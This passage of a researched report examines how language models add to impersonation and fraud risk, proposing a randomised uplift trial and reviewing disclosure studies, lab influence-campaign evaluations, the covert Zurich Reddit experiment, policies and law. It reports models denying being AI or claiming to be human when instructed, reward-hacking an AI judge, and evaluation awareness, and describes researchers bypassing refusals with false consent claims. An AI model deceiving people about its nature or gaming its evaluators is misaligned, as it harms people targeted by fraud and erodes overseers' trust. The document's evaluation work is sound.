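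Many judges use these features to spot a machine, so training for simulation benchmarks could plausibly make a model better at passing as human. But none of those scores measures whether a person would have mistaken the model for a human. The model's style also began to change before it was trained on benchmark tasks, when it had seen only the human interactions. The data may therefore matter more than the benchmark, although a popular benchmark gives developers a reason to collect such data.

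Training a model on people's writing can also make it sound like them without making it better at predicting what they would say. Schwager and colleagues trained three open 8-billion-parameter models on real social media comments. One of them, Ministral, had been writing Luxembourgish replies three times as long as the real ones. After training, its replies were almost the right length but further in meaning from what the users wrote than before. That would be a poor result for a social scientist, but it might suit an impostor whose target is a stranger.

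A benchmark can also stop measuring anything useful once it becomes a training target. Kearns describes models that saw test questions during training, and companies whose selective reporting distorted a popular leaderboard. When Zhou and colleagues used a language model's ratings as the reward, their models learned to exploit the judge, and the researchers had to build detectors to reduce this. If developers trained on a cultural benchmark in the same way, a rising score could mean that their models had become better at impersonation, or only that they had learned to produce what the judge rates highly.

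## How can evaluators measure impersonation uplift directly?

Studies of passing usually compare a machine with a real person. To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare two similar groups of outsiders pretending to belong to a culture or profession, one using a language model and the other using ordinary tools. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, though it wouldn't be especially hard to run.

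### Pretending to be a Kenyan accountant

Suppose researchers recruit several hundred office workers who have never lived in Kenya or worked in accounting. Each spends half an hour preparing, then chats by text for ten minutes with a real Kenyan accountant, who has to decide whether the other person is one too. Everyone gets a search engine, a translation program and a folder of sample business emails, and a randomly chosen half also get a language model. Random assignment should spread good liars and fast typists fairly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in pass rates is probably due to the model. If 30% pass without it and 45% pass with it, the uplift ratio is 0.45/0.30, or 1.5.

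The trial needs no fixed pass mark, because only the difference between the groups matters. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Turing's test was also relative, since he asked whether judges would be wrong about the machine as often as about the human pretender. His figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction.

The meaning of an uplift result depends on which tools the comparison group can use, and many ordinary tools now contain AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that AI built into search engines can contaminate a control group. Participants may also use a chatbot at home or swap tips. Researchers could turn off the AI features and supervise the preparation, which would show how much language models add to the tools people had before. But someone deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare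 it with models already available to anyone, and the uplift over those would probably be much smaller.

A third group, given a model that only translates and corrects their text, could help separate the effect of cultural knowledge from that of fluency. Most of the fraudsters in documented cases seem to have wanted fluent English or Japanese more than cultural knowledge. If the third group passed about as often as the people with the full model, that would suggest that passing in conversation also depends more on fluency than on cultural knowledge.

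The task should be harmless, so nobody asks for money, passwords or access. The pretender and the accountant could discuss what to do when a supplier's invoice goes missing at the end of the month. The trial should allow questions about work and home, since a suspicious colleague would ask them. The Personal Imitation Game, by contrast, withheld the prize from players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic.

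Some of the judges' chat partners should be real Kenyan accountants, because otherwise a judge could be right every time by rejecting everyone. The judges also need an incentive to judge accurately. In that game, a correct verdict earned the judge and the genuine player $5 each, while a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Afterwards, the researchers could show the same chats to payments clerks in Frankfurt, because many targets of fraud are outsiders to the culture being impersonated.

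Ten minutes is probably long enough for a chat. When Wellyanto and colleagues allowed twenty minutes in a pilot study, the judges consistently decided within ten. The Finnish games lasted longer, though judges asked only about five questions on average. In the trial, judges could give one verdict after the first message and another at the end. Comparing the two would show whether a model helps more with a short email or a longer conversation, where a person copying out its replies might start to seem slow.

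The model could also make people worse at impersonation. A pretender who pastes in polished paragraphs might be easier to catch than one who writes two clumsy lines. Evaluators should therefore test for a difference in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

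A harder problem is that the judges know some of their partners are lying, while a payments clerk reading email doesn't. This would probably make passing rates lower in the trial than in real life, but the effect on uplift is less clear. If 90% of unaided outsiders could fool an unsuspecting clerk, even a perfect model couldn't raise the uplift ratio above 1.11.

### How many people it takes

If p₁ and p₂ are the passing rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

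n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a useless model would appear to make a difference in only one trial in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 30% to 45%,

n = [1.96 × 0.685 + 0.84 × 0.676]² / 0.0225,

which comes to just over 162. The trial therefore needs 163 people in each group, or 326 in total. To detect a rise half as large, from 30% to 37.5%, it would need 623 in each group.

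Most existing studies of passing are smaller than this.

| Study | Size |
|---|---|
| Wellyanto and colleagues | 10 rounds of AI against a friend, 20 of AI against the author |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 36 final verdicts |
| Shi and colleagues | 114 judges |
| Gao and colleagues | 60 chats with models, 85 with people |
| Jones and Bergen | 284 participants |

None of these studies compared people who had a model with people who didn't, so none of them measured uplift. A trial that split 36 people into two groups of 18 would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise in the passing rate from 30% to 45%. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the model raised the passing rate to about 75%.

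Even with 326 people, the estimate of uplift would be rough. If the observed rates were 30% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio would run from about 1.1 to 2.0. That would be good evidence that the model helps, but the true benefit could be anything from a small increase to a doubling.

Contamination would make the trial less sensitive. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used a model and benefited fully from it, that group's passing rate would rise to 33%, and the researchers would need 259 people in each group to detect the smaller difference.

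People also drop out. In the Finnish study, 66 people registered and 36 finished. At that rate, the researchers would need about 600 sign-ups to end with 326. If the task frustrated people without a model and the weakest pretenders among them left, the comparison group would look better than it should. Checking how many people left each group, and when, would at least reveal the problem.

Each pretender could hold several chats, but those chats wouldn't be independent, because a good liar tends to do well every time. With three chats each and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure) between one person's results, the trial would need 87 people and 261 chats in each group.

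*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against designing uplift studies around statistical power. After trial runs with volunteers, the researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests made no sense for this kind of study, and that the goal should be a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. They add that regulators aren't currently waiting for a single yes-or-no answer.

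That is reasonable for laboratory work, where every extra participant is costly, but ten-minute chats are much cheaper. At $10 a chat, prizes for 326 pretenders and 163 real accountants would come to less than $5,000, although recruiting the accountants would cost extra. The researchers could also save every request to the model and see whether people wanted slang, facts about Nairobi or corrected grammar. The trial would then provide both an estimate of uplift and the description that the laboratory researchers wanted. If the budget allows only a small trial, the researchers should follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* and state what the trial has too little power to show.

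### Willingness, ability and uplift

The trial measures what people achieve with a model. This is easy to confuse with how often the model agrees to help (its willingness) and how well it performs when it does (its ability).

| Measurement | What the evaluator does | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Asks the model to pose as a Kenyan accountant and counts refusals | Whether the pose would convince anyone |
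| Ability | Has a model with its refusals removed chat with judges | Whether a person could pass without it |
| Uplift | Compares people who have the model with people who don't | Whether passing would lead to a successful fraud |

If evaluators count refusals as failures, they can underestimate a model's ability. A model that refuses half of all requests to pose as an accountant but passes 60% of the time when it agrees would score 30%, the same as a model that always agrees and passes 30% of the time. But a fraudster who knows how to get around the refusals would much prefer the first model.

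Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. This gives a better estimate of the model's ability, but an ordinary user can't get that much help from the public version. An uplift trial could use the public model to measure what a casual fraudster gains, or the helpful-only model to measure what someone gains after defeating the safeguards.

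Willingness depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, covers many kinds of harmful requests in seven languages. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time when developers used it directly, without instructions from Anthropic, and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's website, where it does get such instructions.

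A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) looks at Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes the model more cautious, refusal rates in tests will overstate refusals in real use.

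The wording of a request probably matters even more. A model may refuse to run an openly described influence campaign but agree to play a friendly person on a dating app, as Claude did for the Chinese studio. Requests for a cultural persona rarely look harmful, so a refusal rate on obviously malicious tasks is a poor guide to how often a model would help a fraudster with one.

### What laboratories test now

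The three leading developers treat manipulation differently in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings on a scale that causes severe harm.

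According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not manipulation. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's, does assess harmful manipulation.

That framework has two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

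To test ability, Anthropic puts helpful-only models into simulated social media platforms and tells them to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The models can create accounts, post and track their results, and the simulation bans some accounts and limits how often they can post. The goal is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario, and to inflame divisions between demographic groups with "culturally tailored messaging" in the other. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. The table gives median scores out of 32 at the hardest level.

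| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The model scored near the maximum, so the test can no longer distinguish clearly between levels of ability around the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, so nobody knows whether real people would have trusted the accounts or changed their minds. The ordinary versions of the models refused both tasks.

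The scores are hard to interpret for other reasons too. In July, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, yet it scored only 2.5 points below Mythos 5.1 in the scenario about divisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, reports that a helpful-only Opus model had almost caught up with Mythos 5.1.

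Anthropic tests willingness separately, with 16 influence-operation scenarios and ten conversations for each. A model plays a user who gradually reveals a deceptive aim, such as creating a network of fake citizens for live platforms. Even partial help counts as a failure. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 helped with ordinary campaign messages but wouldn't write the posting schedule and account histories that would make the accounts look independent. In an election test, it repeatedly refused to build a list of supporters with fake identities, but while refusing, it described how someone could build one.

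This last example shows why it's hard to infer uplift from a model's willingness to help. The refusals would look good in a table of results, but the description might still save a propagandist some work, or it might be too obvious to save any. Evaluators could find out only by comparing people who had the model with people who didn't.

Google DeepMind's tests use real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends experiments from the company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, to participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants talked to a model about public policy, finance or health, and some of their decisions had real stakes. The researchers measured how far the model changed beliefs and behaviour (efficacy) and how often it used manipulative tactics (propensity). Propensity is close to willingness, but it also covers tactics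 the model uses without being asked.

Changing human participants' minds is better evidence of harm to people than a campaign against simulated users, but it doesn't show that the model passed as human. An Indian participant might follow a model's financial advice while knowing that it's a machine.

Research on scams has a similar gap. Neither *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* nor the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues measured how much better a novice scammer does with a model.

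None of these tests involves asking members of a culture or profession whether they believed someone was a fellow member. Anthropic could add a simple version of this to its campaign test by having people from the imitated communities read the model's posts mixed with real ones on a private website and pick out the fakes. This would measure ability rather than uplift, but it would at least use human readers, rather than a model, to check whether the "culturally tailored" messages seem local.

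### The Zurich experiment

A covert trial would solve the problem of suspicious judges, because the judges would not know they were judging. University of Zurich researchers tried something close to this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months ending in early 2025, they posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder. They used 13 accounts, as heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports, and told the forum only afterwards.

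The accounts used invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers also tailored some comments to the person they were answering, and these did best, changing that person's mind 18% of the time.

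According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The draft also reported that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments, and suggested that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities undetected.

The results are weak evidence about whether users believed the invented identities, because nobody asked them who they thought they were talking to, and a reader with doubts could have scrolled past without mentioning them. The comparison with human comments also can't show how much the identities added, because the AI comments may have persuaded people with better arguments. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to post the same arguments with and without the identities.

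The researchers defended the experiment by saying they had ethics approval and were studying a real threat. "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," they said, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Their defence has some merit, because propagandists don't ask for consent and people behave differently when they know about an experiment. A trial with volunteers therefore can't fully show how an unsuspecting forum would react.

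The most serious objection is that the users never agreed to take part. The forum banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. Someone who discussed an assault with a supposed fellow survivor could reasonably feel betrayed, however useful the data. The AI also posed as a Black man, and readers might have taken its comments as evidence of what some Black Americans think.

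The approval was also weaker than it sounds. The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the experiment went beyond the values-based arguments the board had approved. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The models had no way to check this, and a fraudster could use the same kind of false claim to get past a refusal.

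Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so the deception produced very little that other researchers can check or build on. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such studies.

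Evaluators can get most of the realism in other ways. Gressel and colleagues told their volunteers about the machine only at the end, and Czybik and colleagues worked within a university's security training. For a trial of passing, Kenyan accountants could agree to a study of how colleagues talk online, knowing that the researchers would hide part of its purpose until afterwards. They would chat with paid participants instead of the public, and could withdraw their data after learning the full purpose. Some would probably guess it, so the researchers should ask about this before revealing it, and check whether the uplift differs among those who didn't guess.

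## Can misuse be stopped at deployment instead?

Even after measuring uplift carefully, a developer would still have to decide what to do about it. One view is that skill at simulating cultural personas is neutral and that only its undisclosed use does harm. If so, developers should keep improving the skill and concentrate on catching deception once the model is deployed.

Stopping misuse at deployment has some merit. A fraudster, a product tester and a staff trainer might all want a model to reply as a Kenyan accountant, but only the fraudster hides from the reader where the reply came from. Making the model worse at the persona would hurt the tester and the trainer too.

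But whether someone discloses their use of AI is a poor test of harm. An accountant in Nairobi who has a model tidy up her English, and doesn't mention it, cheats nobody. A fraudster posing as a Nairobi accountant would still be committing fraud if he added "written with AI" to his invoice email, because he doesn't work in Nairobi. And a government could openly simulate immigrants to plan deportations, as in the example by Luo and colleagues.

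For fraud, the view is roughly right if we replace "undisclosed use" with "use under a false identity". But the provider, the company that runs the model, would have to spot a false claim when the evidence that it's false is usually outside the text.

### A reply, a conversation and an account

Providers can look for misuse in single replies, in whole conversations, or across everything an account does.

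A single reply might contain a request for a password or the name of a real official, but it can't show who will read it or what they'll believe about the sender. Honest requests for personas presumably also far outnumber fraudulent ones, which makes filtering hard. In a hypothetical example, one persona request in 10,000 is for a fraud, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 frauds and 9,999 honest requests, so about 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

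A whole conversation can show more signs of misuse, such as a persona drifting from small talk to an investment tip, or a user asking the model to remove anything that sounds Russian. It also shows whether someone sincerely asked if they were talking to a machine, and what the model answered. But it may not show whether that person had agreed to talk to a machine, which is why the dating-app studio's chats could pass for ordinary role-play. A fraudster can also have the model write the email in one conversation and explain the clerk's answer in another.

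Providers can see from an account how many personas someone runs, how fast they write, which tools they control and who is paying. This is the most informative level for large operations, and providers have rules to protect it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans unauthorised resale of access to Claude and the use of multiple accounts to avoid detection. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required services that give third parties direct access to its models to get approval first. This seems sensible because a reseller can hide hundreds of customers behind one account. Anthropic may also ask users for identity documents, which an outside firm, Persona Identities, collects, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

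An account can still look legitimate while someone is misusing it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on that account would have found a legitimate business. Misuse is also hard to detect from usage patterns when the volume is low, since a fraudster who writes three emails a week leaves hardly any pattern.

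A provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI banned accounts that had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials, but the people behind them used ChatGPT alongside other tools and social media accounts, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Sharing information helps, because authorities and other companies may have seen other parts of the operation. Anthropic reports that it passes intelligence to them where appropriate.

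### Do models admit to being an AI?

If a model always admitted to being a machine, the target could find out by asking, even if the provider hadn't noticed the misuse. Several experiments have tested whether models do this, and the results are discouraging.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025, since revised), Diep tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They came from seven developers, including Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, and ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in six setups: as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician, a small business owner and a plain AI assistant, and with no instructions at all. Diep ran 50 conversations per model in each setup and always asked the same four questions, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge. Another model then marked whether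 the tested model acknowledged being an AI in each of the 19,200 answers.

| Instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Models playing surgeons admitted being an AI least often on the first question, at 3.8%. One model instead described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. Averaged over the four professions, admission rates for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size explained very little of the difference.

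None of the questions was "are you an AI?", so these figures don't show that models lie when asked outright. For a model told to be a surgeon, staying in the role when asked about its training could be a reasonable reading of its instructions. The marking was also generous in one respect, because an answer that admitted to being an AI and then carried on as a surgeon still counted as an admission. Diep used only one wording per profession, describing the surgeon as renowned with 25 years' experience and the adviser as having helped hundreds of clients. The gap between them may therefore come more from the biographies than from the professions.

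A second experiment changed the surgeon's instructions. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate at which models admitted to being an AI from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the specific instruction varied by model, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. It's still an easy improvement for a hospital that wants a simulated surgeon to train its staff, but a fraudster would instruct the model to lie about being an AI.

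Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran two studies that asked models directly whether they were human. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. *RealityTest* (2026) drew its questions from 784 participants in 49 countries. The researchers showed them the end of a conversation, such as a chat with a bank or a dating match, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other side was human. They tested 17 text models and 6 speech models on the direct questions, then gave the three best of each type stricter instructions.

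| Instructions | Gausen and colleagues | *RealityTest*, best six models |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Almost 100% for most models | 75–91% |
| A role | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| Never admit to being an AI | Under 1.5% | 3–27% |

A single sentence is enough to switch off the safeguard of AI disclosure in most conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, admitted to being an AI almost 90% of the time when given no role, but less than 5% of the time when told not to. Gausen and colleagues put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" at the start of the instructions, but admissions stayed below 25% when this was followed by an instruction to hide it.

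Without such an order, the models differed widely. Given only a role to play, Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI in 92% of its text answers, GPT-5.1 in 86% and GPT-4o in 13%. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the language explained very little. Models also admitted this less often in scenarios such as scams than in customer service, although disclosure matters more for protecting people in scams.

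Only 31% of the replies that *RealityTest* collected asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, even though the researchers had told participants to find out. Another 18% asked about personal details, such as whether the other side was married, and 11% asked for something like a video call. Direct questions were rarer in the dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real match. If 31% of people with doubts ask directly, and a model told to hide its identity admits it at most 27% of the time, only about 8% of them would get an admission by asking, and people without doubts wouldn't ask at all.

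Newer models may not be much better. Wynne's 2026 workshop paper *Is This a Bot?* reports that all eight flagship models tested hid their identity when the customer deploying them told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without such an instruction when the task rewarded it.

None of these studies tested a national persona, and the rule that Gausen and colleagues propose would place few limits on such personas. They want a model to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it's an AI or a human, but would let it stay in its role when asked "are you a woman?" or "are you a maths tutor?" By the same reasoning, a persona could answer yes to "are you Kenyan?" and "are you an accountant?" The rule protects companion apps and training exercises, but it helps a payments clerk only if the clerk thinks to ask whether the persona is an AI.

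### What the laboratories allow

The main laboratories' policies allow role-play and forbid deception, but they draw the line in slightly different places.

Anthropic's usage policy is the most explicit about personas. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It bans fake personas that mislead people about where content comes from, how widely people hold a view, or whether they're dealing with a human. It exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they're AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface, so a companion app could label its Kenyan accountant as AI once and then let the persona talk freely. Anyone who uses Claude to give individuals medical, legal or financial advice must also disclose that they use AI and have a qualified person review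 the advice.

OpenAI bans deceit, fraud and impersonation in general terms. It also forbids customers from stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials, so a public advice service couldn't present its chatbot as the renowned neurosurgeon from Diep's experiment. OpenAI's *Service terms* require customers who use one synthetic voice feature to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

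Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* depends more on intent. It bans impersonating an individual without explicit disclosure, and making misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health and finance, when either is done "in order to deceive". This allows harmless imitation, but a provider can rarely tell someone's purpose from a single reply.

All three policies allow the software tester to use the Kenyan accountant persona but prohibit the fraudster from doing so. The disclosure tests show that the models do little to enforce these rules themselves. A customer who orders a chatbot to claim it's human breaks Anthropic's policy, yet Wynne found that every model tested obeyed orders to conceal that it was an AI. The policies therefore mostly give a provider grounds to close an account after the provider has found the deception some other way.

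### What the law requires

In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force six days earlier, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The duties apply whatever a system's risk category, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

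Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists what Article 50 covers: AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric data, deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Providers, who develop the systems or have them developed, are responsible for the first two, and deployers, who use the systems professionally, are responsible for the rest. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*, providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start labelling their output.

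In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, finalised its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*. The rule forbids anyone to pose as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents in interstate commerce, whether or not they use AI. It also forbids false claims of affiliation with them and lets the FTC seek civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*.

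The FTC proposed two extensions at the same time, the first of which would have covered the impersonation of individuals. The second would have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Issues Supplemental Rulemaking to Combat Impersonation Fraud* (2024). Legal Dive warned that the supplier provision could reach companies whose AI tools scammers use. The agency doesn't seem to have finalized either extension, so the rule targets the impostor and generally not the company that built the model.

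Some state laws put the duty on AI companies instead. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system whose advertising or functionality uses terms implying a health care licence. It also bans any suggestion that a licensed human is providing the care. Professional licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*.

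The table shows roughly how the three sets of rules would apply to some typical cases, if each case happened where the relevant rules are in force.

| Case | EU duty to reveal an AI | FTC rule | California health law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot posing as a human on a dating app | Yes | No | No |
| Person sends an AI-written email as a firm's real head of accounts | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Person sends an AI-written email as an invented employee of that firm | Probably not | Yes | No |
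| Chatbot posing as a licensed nurse | Yes | Only if it claims a false tie to a business or government body | Yes |
| Chatbot posing as a qualified accountant | Yes | Only if it claims a false tie to a business or government body | No |

The EU duty probably doesn't cover the emails, because the clerk is corresponding with a person who is using a model. The provider may have to mark the text as synthetic, but that won't help a clerk whose email program doesn't look for the mark. Ordinary fraud law still applies whenever someone lies to get money. The newer rules mainly add duties for companies that want to obey the law, and they let authorities take enforcement action before anyone has lost money.

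### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the biggest gap in this approach. A fraudster who runs one on his own computer has no account for a provider to close, and no provider can monitor what he does. Article 50 also covers openly released systems, but he can ignore it. Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure built into a model is the only safeguard that deployers can't remove on their own. That seems wrong for open models, because anyone with some technical skill can retrain them. Shi and colleagues spent less than five dollars training a small one to imitate a particular person, and training a model to deny being an AI is unlikely to be much harder.

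Open models are also already good enough for some of this work. Czybik and colleagues ran their whole phishing system on them, and the autonomous influence campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported in September 2026 used open Chinese models. If providers of closed models get better at catching impostors, more impostors will presumably switch to open models.

A persona still has to reach someone and get something from them. The fraudster needs a mailbox that the firm's filters will accept and a bank account to receive the money, and neither depends on which model wrote the email. The payments team can phone Nairobi on a number it already has before it changes any bank details. Disabling botnets seems to have cut phishing in Japan regardless of which models the criminals used. A platform could also catch a network like LKM's from the timing of its articles, without knowing where the text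 came from.

I find this reply more convincing for fraud than for any other misuse, but even fraud checks can fail. Hijacked Japanese mailboxes passed the usual authentication checks, and North Korean workers got through companies' hiring processes under false names. Bank checks also don't help when the operator wants information or influence, as with the cloned Iranian activist, whose contacts weren't sending him money. Anthropic could step in because the clone ran on Claude. If the operators had used an open model, the messaging platform might have been the only company able to notice.

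## How should evaluators weigh cultural competence against misuse?

An impostor can run an open model that no provider monitors, so some of the responsibility falls on the people who build cultural benchmarks and persona datasets. They must decide what to publish before they know who will use it. Most cultural benchmarks need few restrictions because they reward good service or accurate predictions about groups. Tests and training data that reward a model for passing as a member of a group need more restrictions.

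### What persona papers do about impersonation

Researchers who publish persona tools often name impersonation as a risk without measuring it. In their October 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues call it a central ethical concern, but none of their 2,460 tasks tests for it. They also prohibit some uses, such as impersonating named living people and scripting deceptive persuasion. But they released the tasks under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse for any purpose with attribution, so the prohibition is little more than a request.

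Zhou and colleagues warn that people could use their simulation model to impersonate real people or demographic groups, or to pass off synthetic research participants as human. The model scored 11.9 on one automatic measure of how human its writing looked, compared with 7.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most human-like of the leading commercial models in the comparison. But the researchers didn't test whether their model could fool anyone. They released the training data, the benchmark and the finished model with a research licence and advice to label its output as synthetic, both of which an impostor can ignore.

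Schwager and colleagues warn that five to ten public comments might be enough to imitate someone, so an impostor wouldn't have to break into that person's account. They don't propose a safeguard. Their warning is also untested, since they compared the imitations with real comments only by automatic measures. It could well be right when the impostor is trying to fool strangers. It may be too strong for people who know the person being imitated, since the small model that Shi and colleagues trained on 500 messages usually failed to fool friends and relatives.

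None of the three papers includes a test of impersonation, probably because such a test needs human judges and all three used automatic scoring. Naming the risk is still better than ignoring it, but a developer deciding whether to release similar data can't tell from these statements how large the risk is.

Some researchers have held back part of their data instead. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion short descriptions of people. They gave a model web pages and asked who would be likely to read or write each one, which produced entries such as a nurse who gives injections to children. They then asked who was close to each persona, to add people who leave few traces online, such as the nurse's patients. They first released 200,000 personas, and Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024)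 page described the data as intended for research only. In February 2025 they added 370 million "expert personas".

The early limit probably did little to prevent impersonation. Anyone with a capable model could repeat the method Ge and colleagues published, and a fraudster doesn't need a database to come up with a persona such as a nurse. Ge and colleagues worried mainly that rivals could use the personas to copy the abilities of leading models. In their ethics section, they also warn that varied writing styles make machine-written text harder to recognise, but they don't mention impersonation.

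*MatrAIx* (2026) describes a much larger collection from August 2026, with 8.3 billion persona records. One million of them were released for research, which is still far more invented people than an impostor is likely to need. The dating-app studio that Anthropic caught ran about 4,700.

### Four positions

Supporters of open publication and policing misuse can point out that critics were able to show that survey benchmarks may reward personas with hardly any national differences because survey data is public. Huang and colleagues argue that regulators and auditors need tests that anyone can repeat to judge how a persona prompt changes an agent's behaviour. Luo and colleagues similarly want boundaries "not on the technology itself, but on the conditions" under which simulations may inform important decisions.

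Policing misuse works best when someone can identify the user and hold them to account. Luo and colleagues write about governments, whose officials have to explain their decisions. Fraud rings face no such requirement, and nobody can recall a dataset once people have copied it.

Another position is to publish most of the material and restrict the riskiest part. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a system that creates varied populations of personas by writing a short description of each one and then expanding it. A developer could apply this restriction at the first step by filtering out hostile or antisocial personas. The paper separately warns that people could use the system to create bots or run disinformation campaigns.

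A filter for hostile personas wouldn't do much to stop propaganda. A propagandist who invents two hundred Ghanaians mostly needs them to be ordinary people who disagree with one another, and the system is designed to provide that variety. Anyone with the code could also remove the filter. Restrictions make more sense where the risky part is easy to separate from the rest, such as a record of what gave each impostor away.

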